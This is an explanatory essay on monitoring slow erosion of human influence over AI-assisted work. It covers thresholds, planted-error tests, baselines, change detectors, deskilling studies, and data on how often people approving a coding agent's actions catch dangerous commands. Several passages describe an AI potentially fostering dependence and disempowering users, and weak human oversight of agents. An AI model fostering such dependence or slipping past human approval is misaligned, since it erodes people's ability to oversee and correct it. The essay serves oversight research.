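Replacing thresholds with general vigilance would be a mistake, because a threshold commits people to a response before they have a strong reason to avoid it. As the MWCB Working Group recalls, the official inquiry into the 1987 market crash argued that markets will stop anyway when buyers run out, and that planned halts are much better than the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

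Some evidence suggests that thresholds in AI policies have this effect. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had the stricter set of safeguards running by May 2025. GovAI argues that the old promise to pause increased the damage to the company's reputation if it released a model without adequate protection. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway is unlikely to cause as much outcry as breaking that promise would have.

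Outsiders can also check whether a company kept to a threshold, if they can measure the quantity. It is much harder for them to show that a trend has gone too far. When the override rate falls, the manager of the benefits office can say that the drafts have improved, that this year's claims are easier or that it was an odd quarter. Any of these may be true, and each is a reason to wait for more data. Without an agreed limit, the discussion can go on for years while the rate keeps falling.

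A threshold gives people a reason to change their behaviour as they approach it. In 2016 a committee advising on US market structure pointed to some evidence from China that investors sold faster as the market neared a 7% limit, because they wanted to get out before trading stopped. The MWCB Working Group looked for this "magnet effect" in the US falls of March 2020 and found no evidence of it at the 7% and 13% triggers. AI companies may be more exposed to a version of this problem because, unlike traders, who can't redefine the S&P 500, they usually choose their own tests, interpret the results and write the next version of the policy.

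The argument for thresholds is therefore convincing when someone independent measures the quantity, but much weaker when the people bound by the limit also decide whether they have reached it. The argument also does not justify the particular quantities that current rules use. A legislature could set a binding limit on the loss of human influence, as it does for deaths or property damage, but only after people had agreed on what to count.

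## Choosing what to measure

Researchers are still proposing ways to measure human influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. To start monitoring now, an office or ministry needs something simpler that its staff can count the same way this year and ten years later.

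### Four quantities

It helps to measure four things separately, because they can move in different directions: how much work people delegate to AI, how often they intervene, whether their interventions change the outcome, and whether they could still do the work without the AI. In the benefits office, the AI already drafts every decision, so delegation is at 100% and can't rise. Someone who monitored only delegation would see no change while the officers fell out of practice.

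| Quantity | Possible measure in the benefits office | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Share of decisions that the AI drafts | It stays at 100% whatever happens to the officers |
| Intervention | Override rate | It falls if the drafts improve |
| Effect of intervention | Share of known errors that officers correct | Test errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Ability to work without AI | Accuracy and speed on claims that come without a draft | Officers may try harder during a test |

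Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The benefits office can manage without officers who know every regulation by heart, but it needs people who can recognise and correct a wrong decision, so those are the skills to test.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Only a few of them already have a long run of usable data.

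| Area | Proposed indicator | Are there data? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Yes, for more than a century in the US |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard measure |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | No |
| Economy | Money that AI systems spend without supervision | No |
| Economy | Division of wealth between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people | In part, from company accounts |
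| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI produces | In part, but much content carries no label |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | In part, from individual companies |
| Culture | AI's ability to move people, persuade them or create ideologies | In part, from tests of individual models |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Yes, anyone can calculate it from published laws |
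| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Very little |
| Politics | Whether voting and other democratic methods still affect outcomes | In part, but the right measure is disputed |

The indicators with the best data are only loosely connected to influence. Labour's share of GDP is some guide to workers' bargaining power, but people could keep their pay for years after they stopped making the important decisions. The readability of laws is also an imperfect guide, because laws were becoming hard to read long before anyone used AI to draft them. The indicators closest to influence, such as the share of company decisions that AI makes, have almost no data, partly because companies would have to agree on what counts as a decision. None of the proposed indicators directly measures whether people could take the work back from AI.

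Some newer projects may fill part of the gap. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced a dashboard, built with the payroll company ADP's research arm, that tracks employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society in one place. Employment figures are useful because somebody already collects them every month, but they rise and fall for many reasons besides AI and do not show who makes decisions in the jobs that remain.

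### Delegating more and interrupting more

The most detailed data on delegation come from programming. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code normally asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

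This alone does not show that people give up oversight as they get used to a tool, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check every step before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

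This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it seems. Users who have turned off permission requests can no longer refuse them, so interrupting becomes their main way to object. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

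The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, rather than of everyone over time. The data cover only users who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better work, at least when Claude judges what counts as a success, as it did here.

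An indicator can also move because the mix of users has changed, even if no individual behaves differently. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1% of turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled, and Anthropic suspects that newcomers were part of the reason. Tracking the same group of people over time, or reporting newcomers separately, avoids this problem.

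Changes to the product can do more damage to an indicator. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where software checks each action so the user does not have to. After that date, a rise in automatic approval is no longer evidence that users have chosen to delegate more, and the figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Anyone who plans to follow an indicator for years should expect such changes and, where possible, run the old and new measures side by side for a while.

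### A rising trend with several explanations

*Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study measured the potential for harm because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

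That sample was a snapshot, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

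The researchers could not explain the increase. People brought more questions about relationships and other high-risk subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics cannot fully explain it. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released two new models, but it continued over several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared at once. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability. They may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

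Improvements in the AI could even have caused part of the trend. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 50 are complaints about plain mistakes and 5 others are worrying. If the model improves and half the complaints disappear, 75 conversations remain, and 5 of them are still worrying. The share of worrying conversations has risen from 5% to 6.7%, even though nobody is relying on the AI more.

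A random sample of all conversations, classified the same way every quarter, would have removed the doubt about who leaves ratings. Nobody can collect that sample later if the company has deleted the conversations, so an organisation that wants to know in 2030 whether its staff have changed has to decide now which records to keep.

### Could people still do the work?

The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skills when they use AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot these growths in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three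 months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a very large one. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

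Critics offered several other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objected that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking.

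The difference in patients is probably the weaker objection. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so this should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, but the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The extra workload is harder to dismiss. It also matters that the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, although these were rare enough that a modest decline could have gone undetected.

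A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped; three of the six improved and three declined. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

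Both results may be right, because the Polish researchers tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian researchers tested them after it was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once people work without AI again. That would help an office that plans to retrain its staff, but not one facing a sudden outage, when people have to do the work on the first day. The Norwegian trial also counted only larger polyps, whose size the doctors estimated themselves, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

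The evidence of skill loss is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the research on deskilling in colonoscopy as inconsistent. Replying to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two co-authors said it was designed to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

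Outside medicine, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes two studies that bear on longer periods. In one, accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade had forgotten several routine tasks when it was taken away. In the other, a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. This shows people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. An organisation could still lose the skill this way, but more slowly, as experienced staff retire and are replaced by people who have never done the work unaided.

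In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill may be a reasonable trade-off, since doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of practice with the AI switched off.

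Each quarter, the benefits office could do the same by giving every officer some claims without an AI draft and recording their accuracy and speed. If officers remain accurate but take three times as long as they once did, the office would need three times as many of them to work without the AI, and the manager should know whether it could hire that many.

### One override rate, two explanations

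The override rate depends on both the drafts and the officers. If officers never change a correct draft, the override rate equals the share of drafts that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that officers catch. Suppose that in week 0, 15% of drafts are wrong and officers catch 80% of the wrong ones. The override rate is then 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%.

By week 40 the underlying rate has fallen to 10%. Either factor could account for this.

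| | Week 0 | Week 40 if the drafts improved | Week 40 if the officers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are wrong | 15% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Wrong drafts that officers catch | 80% | 80% | 66.7% |
| Override rate | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions sent to claimants | 3% | 2.5% | 5% |

If the drafts have improved, claimants are slightly better off than before, but in the other case they receive twice as many wrong decisions as in the first. The manager sees an override rate of 10% in both cases. Wrong decisions can also increase while the override rate stays the same. If a software update made 20% of drafts wrong and officers caught only 60% of them, the override rate would still be 12%, but 8% of all decisions would be wrong.

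More data of the same kind won't help, because the manager has one number and two unknowns.

### Inserting known errors

The office can measure how well its officers catch mistakes by planting errors in some drafts. Senior staff take old claims whose correct outcome is settled, put an error into the draft for each one, and mix these drafts in with the ordinary work. Officers know that the tests take place but not which drafts are tests, and a supervisor removes the test cases before any letter goes out.

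Suppose the office inserts 200 such cases a year, and the officers catch 160 (80%) in the first year and 120 (60%) in the second. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the office can compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a result. For a share p measured on n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.8 percentage points for the first year and 3.5 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.5²), or about 4.5 points. The 20-point fall is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a fall that large less than once in 100,000 times.

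With only 50 cases a year, the same fall would be 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but easy to dispute. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If two tired officers received most of them, the result would reflect those two more than the office, so the cases should be spread evenly among officers.

Rechecking 200 real decisions that officers have approved is also worth doing, but it is a much weaker test than planting errors because most approved decisions are correct. If 15% of drafts are wrong and the share of these that officers catch falls from 80% to 60%, the share of approved decisions that are wrong rises from 3.4% to 6.6%. In samples of 200, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The office would have to recheck roughly nine times as many decisions to get as clear a result as planted errors give.

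Anthropic ran a one-off test of this kind on people supervising a coding agent. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

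Ordinary usage figures could not have shown how often people miss dangerous commands. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so careful and careless users would both approve nearly all of them. The test also has limits, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing human approval with its own software. But even if real users catch dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

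Planted errors have to stay equally difficult from year to year, or changes in the scores will partly reflect changes in the tests. The office can write several years' worth of cases at the start, sort them by difficulty and draw the same mixture each time. Some test drafts should be correct but look odd, because an officer who changed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the office held one round in week 0 and the next in week 52, the second would come 12 weeks after the last moment to start the training. Spreading the cases over the year, at about four a week, gives earlier but less certain results.

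### When an indicator becomes a target

Once people are rewarded or punished for a number, they find ways to change the number without changing what it was meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If the manager of the benefits office announced that the override rate must stay at 12%, busy officers could meet the target by rewording a few harmless sentences in correct drafts. The rate would recover within a week but would no longer be useful as a warning.

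Rules can have the same effect. A law that limited how many decisions a company could leave to AI might lead it to pay someone to sign off on the AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around such limits, and to try harder the more the limits cost them. Anthropic also argues against requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its figures suggest that it matters what people are asked to approve, since users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

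User satisfaction is an especially poor target. In the rated conversations that *Who's in Charge?* examined, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The exception was conversations that showed signs that people had acted on the AI's words, often with regret, which scored well below average. A company that trained its AI to maximise immediate approval could therefore make people more dependent while its satisfaction figures improved. The paper also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

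Planted errors can also become a target. If officers' pay depended on catching them, officers would soon learn to recognize them, perhaps because test claims are older or their mistakes tidier. They would then score 80% on the tests while missing real errors. To make this less likely, the office can use the results to decide on training and staffing for the whole team, but not individual pay or promotion. Somebody outside the team should write the cases and keep them secret.

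The office should also keep rechecking a random sample of real decisions. This is the weaker test, but officers can't prepare for it because any decision might be in the sample. If officers still catch as many planted errors but the rechecks find more and more real ones, either the drafts have become worse or the officers have learned to recognise planted errors. Rechecking drafts before officers see them, as well as the final decisions, can help the office tell which has happened.

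## Choosing the reference point: baselines that adapt and baselines that stay fixed

The manager of the benefits office can't tell whether an override rate of 10% is low without a baseline to compare it with. The manager could use an adaptive baseline, which moves with recent data, or a frozen baseline, which people fix at a stated date and change only by a recorded decision. Commercial monitoring services promote adaptive baselines for good reasons, but a baseline that moves with recent data is poor at detecting slow change.

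### Why software recalculates "normal"

A fixed limit goes out of date as a business grows. Datadog's guide *Anomaly Monitor* gives the example of logins to a growing website. Suppose the site has 1,000 logins an hour and its owner sets an alarm to sound if they fall below 500. Once traffic has grown to 4,000, the site could lose seven-eighths of its logins before the alarm sounded. An alarm with a fixed upper limit would instead sound all the time.

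Regular cycles cause similar trouble, because a limit that suits a weekday afternoon will produce a false alarm every Sunday night. Datadog's software can compare each Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays. A company that monitors hundreds of quantities also has no time to keep adjusting a limit for each one. Microsoft made this argument when it extended adaptive alarms to more kinds of data in 2026. Petri's *Azure Monitor Adds Dynamic Thresholds to Detect Log Anomalies Without Manual Limits* quotes the company as saying that fixed limits "can quickly become outdated".

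### What happens to a steady decline

A simple adaptive baseline moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way towards each new value. With a λ of 0.1, a baseline of 12% moves to 11.9% if this week's figure is 11%.

Now suppose the figure falls by s every week, and let g be the gap between the baseline and the latest figure. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap, and the next week's decline adds s, so the new gap is (1 − λ)g + s. The gap grows until the amount closed, λg, equals s. It then stays at s/λ, however far the figure falls.

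In the benefits office, s is 0.05 percentage points a week. With λ = 0.1, the gap can't grow beyond 0.05/0.1, or 0.5 points.

| Week | Underlying override rate | Adaptive baseline | Gap from adaptive baseline | Gap from baseline frozen at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 11% | 11.4% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 40 | 10% | 10.5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 80 | 8% | 8.5% | 0.5 | 4 |

If the alarm sounds when the weekly figure is 3 points below the adaptive baseline, the trend alone will never set it off. The same is true of any decline slower than 0.3 points a week. At just under that speed, the override rate would fall from 12% to the unsafe level of 8% in about 14 weeks.

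Chance variation can still set off the alarm, about once in 580 weeks in a steady office and about once in 135 weeks during the decline. But once the gap has settled, the alarm is no more likely to sound in week 80 than in week 40, although the office is in much more danger by then. A manager who looked into one of these alarms would probably find the next week's figure back in the normal range.

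Lowering the alarm to 0.4 points would make it sound about one week in three even if nothing had changed, because the weekly figure varies by chance. A slower baseline helps only a little. With λ = 0.01, the gap would eventually approach 5 points, but it would not reach 3 until week 91, 11 weeks after the harm begins.

### Moving averages and baselines that follow the trend

A moving average has the same weakness. The last n weekly figures are on average (n + 1)/2 weeks old, so a steady decline leaves a constant gap of s(n + 1)/2. For the office, that is 0.35 points with a 13-week average and about 1.3 points with a 52-week one. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes seasonal effects but leaves a constant gap of 52 × 0.05, or 2.6 points. People who judge the weather by recent years make the same kind of comparison.

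Some software also estimates the trend itself. Amazon's cloud monitoring service, CloudWatch, looks for trends as well as daily and weekly patterns, according to Amazon's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*. If a model correctly predicts that the override rate will fall by 0.05 points next week, even the small constant gap disappears.

The width of the normal range can also hide a trend. In an example from the same guide, an alarm compares each value with the median of the previous hour and allows three standard deviations either way. If the value falls by *s* every minute, it will be about 31*s* below the median. But the fall also spreads out the hour's values, giving them a standard deviation of about 17*s*. The permitted range then extends about 52*s* below the median, so a steady fall stays inside it at any speed.

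### What the suppliers say

Microsoft's current documentation for Azure Monitor, the monitoring service for its cloud, states that slow changes in behaviour "probably won't trigger an alert". The service calculates its limits from the last 10 days of data. An older version of the page, *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, contains the same warning.

AWS treats the same property as an advantage. *Operationalizing CloudWatch Anomaly Detection* says the software can adapt to a "slow, long-term trend", so nobody has to adjust the alarm by hand. Both companies are right about their own examples. If a server gets busier because a shop has more customers, the shop's engineers don't want an alarm about it. In the benefits office, however, the manager most needs to know about the slow trend.

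Some monitoring services can keep sudden failures from distorting the baseline. Since 2022, Azure Monitor has recognised long outages and left them out of its calculations (Microsoft, *Generally available*, 2022). CloudWatch lets users exclude unusual periods. Neither method helps much with a slow decline, because nobody can exclude a bad period without knowing when it began.

### Price bands for single shares

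US stock exchanges use a moving reference to protect individual shares from sudden jumps in price. Under the Limit Up/Limit Down Plan, trades may take place only within a band around a reference price, the average price of the last five minutes' trades. For a large company's shares priced above $3, the band extends 5% either side for most of the day. If the price reaches the edge of the band and the market doesn't recover within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

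Suppose such a share falls by 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average will be about 2.5% above the latest price. The exchanges update the reference only when it would move by at least 1%, which can widen the gap by about one more percentage point. The price therefore stays within about 3.5% of the reference and never reaches the 5% limit, but after an hour the share has lost 45% of its value. The market-wide circuit breaker wouldn't be triggered either unless the whole index fell.

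Real prices are much less steady, so a share that lost 45% in an hour would probably hit the band several times. The bands are not meant to prevent such a loss. An order in the Federal Register distinguishes erroneous trades and brief shortages of buyers or sellers from "more fundamental price moves", which the trading pauses are supposed to accommodate.

### Freezing the baseline

With a baseline frozen at 12%, the gap grows as long as the decline continues. The trend would trigger the 3-point alarm in week 60, which is 20 weeks before the harm but 20 weeks too late to start the officers' training. The office would need a more sensitive detector as well as a fixed reference.

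A frozen baseline has to be accurate, because any error in it affects every later comparison. A single week's figure could easily be a point too high or too low, but the average of 25 steady weeks would have a standard error of 0.2 points. If the override rate varied with the seasons, the office could freeze a whole year of figures and compare each later January with the January of the frozen year.

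The date of the baseline matters just as much. If the manager began monitoring in week 40 and froze the rate at 10%, half of the decline towards the unsafe level would already count as normal. Older records can prevent this mistake. If there are none, the manager can at least plant errors to measure how well the officers catch them now.

### When the world has rightly changed

Suppose the supplier improves the AI, and the share of drafts that are wrong falls from 15% to 7.5%. If officers still catch 80% of the wrong ones, the override rate drops to 6% and only 1.5% of decisions are wrong, half as many as before. But the override rate would still be 6 points below the frozen baseline, and the alarm would sound nearly every week until someone changed the baseline or started ignoring the alarm.

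An adaptive baseline with λ = 0.1 would stop the alarm after about seven weeks. But it adapts to good and bad changes alike, so it would also stop the alarm if the rate had dropped to 6% because the officers had suddenly begun to catch only 40% of the errors, leaving 9% of decisions wrong.

European gas prices show how hard it can be to interpret a large departure from normal. They reached record levels in August 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas supplies. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, noted in its *Response regarding the current level of margins and of excessive volatility* (2022) that trading halts had been very rare on the relevant exchanges. A baseline frozen before the invasion would have shown that prices were abnormal. But ESMA later found that the gas futures markets had functioned appropriately, and that the surge was consistent with an urgent need to refill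 gas storage before winter. Halting trading wouldn't have produced any more gas. An alarm based on an old baseline should usually start an investigation, and trigger an automatic halt only if people have already established that a halt would help.

An outdated reference can do direct harm when it controls what people may do. ESMA's *On the implementation and functioning of the Intra-day Volatility Management Mechanism* (2023) examined temporary price limits on energy markets. On exchanges with very few trades, the last price could be so old that limits based on it would probably block reasonable orders. Several of these exchanges avoided this by allowing very large price changes, but such wide limits do little to prevent excessive movements.

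### Keeping two baselines

Weather services need a recent baseline for decisions such as when to plant crops, and a fixed one for measuring climate change. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) therefore updates its 30-year averages every decade but still recommends 1961–1990 for tracking long-term change, according to WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate*. It also measures warming from 1850–1900 for the Paris Agreement's temperature targets.

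European exchanges normally have to use two reference prices. A "dynamic" circuit breaker limits the jump from one trade to the next, and a "static" one limits the total change from a price such as the previous day's close. Together they can catch both a sudden jump and a series of small steps within a day. However, a reference like the previous day's close lasts only a day, so the static breaker misses slow declines over several days, as the US market-wide breakers do.

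The benefits office could run a fast baseline (λ = 0.1) and a slow one (λ = 0.01) and watch the difference between them. If both had settled at 12% before the decline began, they would be about 1 point apart by week 36, just in time to start the training. Averaging removes most of the weekly variation, so chance would typically move the difference by only about 0.2 points. Watching the difference is therefore much better than comparing single weeks with either baseline, and after a legitimate change the two baselines would eventually converge again on their own.

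This method still has a limit, because the slow baseline moves too. An alarm set at a difference of 1 point would never respond to a decline slower than about 0.011 points a week. At that rate, the office would fall from 12% to 8% in about seven years. Of the three baselines, only a frozen one would eventually show any decline, however slow.

### Comparing with people the change has not affected

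A comparison group can help show why something changed, which even a perfect record of the past can't do. The office could keep a few officers deciding claims without AI drafts, and give them and their colleagues the same test drafts with planted errors.

Suppose the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 60% among officers who use the AI, and from 80% to 75% in the comparison group. Harder tests or new benefit rules might explain the 5-point fall that both groups share, but they are less likely to explain the other 15 points, which probably result from working with the AI. The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group, which is one reason its critics could blame the doctors' workload.

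The EU used a similar comparison when it introduced a temporary ceiling on gas prices in 2023. As ESMA explains, the rule took account of the difference between the main European gas price and a reference based mainly on liquefied natural gas prices. When one price rises without the others, the cause may be local rather than a general shortage.

Comparison groups cost money, and small ones give uncertain results. If both groups in the office checked 200 test drafts a year, the 15-point difference would be about 2.4 standard errors. If the comparison group checked 50 a year, it would be about 1.6, which chance could easily produce. The office should also choose the group's members by lot, since volunteers might be unusually good at working alone. The larger difficulty is that groups working without AI disappear as it spreads. One office can leave a few people out of a change, but once every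 employer in a country has adopted AI, there may be nobody left to compare with.

### Changing a baseline only by recorded decision

Software can change a baseline without anyone deciding to change it. When CloudWatch finds a model that fits the data better, it switches to that model and the normal range changes, according to AWS's *Why did my outlier detector bands in CloudWatch change suddenly?*. This is convenient for a busy website, but with a slow hazard, a chart may look reassuring only because the baseline has moved.

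Some suppliers offer more control. AWS IoT SiteWise, a service for industrial equipment, lets users schedule retraining at intervals of 30 days to a year and choose who puts the new model into use (AWS, 2025). The benefits office could similarly let software propose a new baseline but require a named person to approve it. The record of each change should give the old and new values, the date, the reason and the evidence.

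The evidence for resetting a baseline has to come from something other than the indicator itself, so a low override rate can't justify a lower baseline for the override rate. If the manager wants to reset that baseline from 12% to 6% because the drafts have improved, a fresh check of the drafts should show fewer errors, and the officers should still catch about 80% of planted errors.

It also helps to agree on what would justify a change before anyone is tired of the alarm. The draft rules for circuit breakers in ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) require exchanges to document their method and review it at least once a year. Exchanges must also state how often they plan to update each reference price and list circumstances that could justify an extraordinary update. PreventionWeb reported a stricter proposed test for the 1961–1990 climate baseline, which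 scientists would keep until there was "a compelling scientific case for changing it".

Frequent resets can recreate the original problem even if someone records each one. If the office reset its baseline to the current rate every year, each annual review would show a fall of about 2.6 points, but none would show the cumulative fall. The office should therefore keep the original 12% on the chart beside any new baseline, and anyone who approves a reset should have to state how far the new value is from both the original and the previous baseline.

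## Choosing a change detector and working out how long it needs

The benefits office can compare each week's override rate with its frozen baseline of 12%. The manager still has to decide how large a drop must be, and how long it must last, to count as a real decline. A change detector is a statistical rule for deciding this. It checks data as they arrive and signals when their source seems to have changed.

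### False alarms and delay

A more sensitive detector also gives more false alarms. Statisticians describe this tradeoff with two numbers. The average run length is the mean number of observations before the detector signals, and it should be long when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the signal.

In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a series whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see on a chart. Their detector, with a threshold of 2, signalled the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) tried a different detector on a change of the same size, and it needed about 500 observations. Chance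 strongly affects any single run, so researchers compare averages over many runs.

A detector with a long average run length can still give a false alarm early. If it signals falsely once every 740 weeks on average, or about once in 14 years, it has about a 7% chance of doing so in any one year.

### A rule that looks at one week

The oldest detector, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit. For a decline, it signals when

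x_t < μ₀ − Lσ

Here x_t is this week's figure, μ₀ is the frozen baseline, σ is the standard deviation of the weekly variation, and L is usually 3. In the benefits office, the rule signals when the weekly override rate falls below 9%. If the underlying rate stays at 12%, the probability of a signal in any week is 0.00135, so the average run length is 1/0.00135, or about 740 weeks.

During the decline, the trend alone would not reach 9% until week 60, but chance variation usually produces such a figure much sooner. In week t the underlying rate is 12 − 0.05t, so the chance of a signal that week is

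p_t = Φ(0.05t − 3)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The office reaches week t without a signal with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_t). Adding up these probabilities for every week from week 0 gives the average delay, which is about 31 weeks.

That leaves nine weeks before the officers' training must start. But the delay varies a lot, and there is a 16% chance that the rule will not have signalled by week 40. When it does signal, the manager has only one bad week to point to, which colleagues can easily explain away.

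Xie and colleagues attribute the rule's weakness to "information loss", because it ignores every earlier observation. The rule is better suited to sudden failures, since no other detector with the same rate of false alarms has a better chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

A simple improvement is to add a rule about runs of similar results, one of the methods that *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared. For example, the manager could track results by hand and act after eight weeks in a row below 12%. A steady office would produce such a run about once in 510 weeks, and the declining office after about 25 weeks on average.

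### Adding up small differences

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the figures have fallen below the baseline. Each week the office calculates

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (μ₀ − x_t)/σ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

and the detector signals when C_t exceeds h. The allowance k makes the total drift back towards zero when nothing has changed, and h sets how much evidence the office needs before it acts.

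With k = 0.25, an override rate of 11.5% in the first week brings the total to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If the next figure is 12.3%, the sum is 0.25 − 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.3, so the total resets to zero. A third figure of 11.2% raises it to 0.55. A single week has little effect, but a long series of slightly low figures steadily raises the total.

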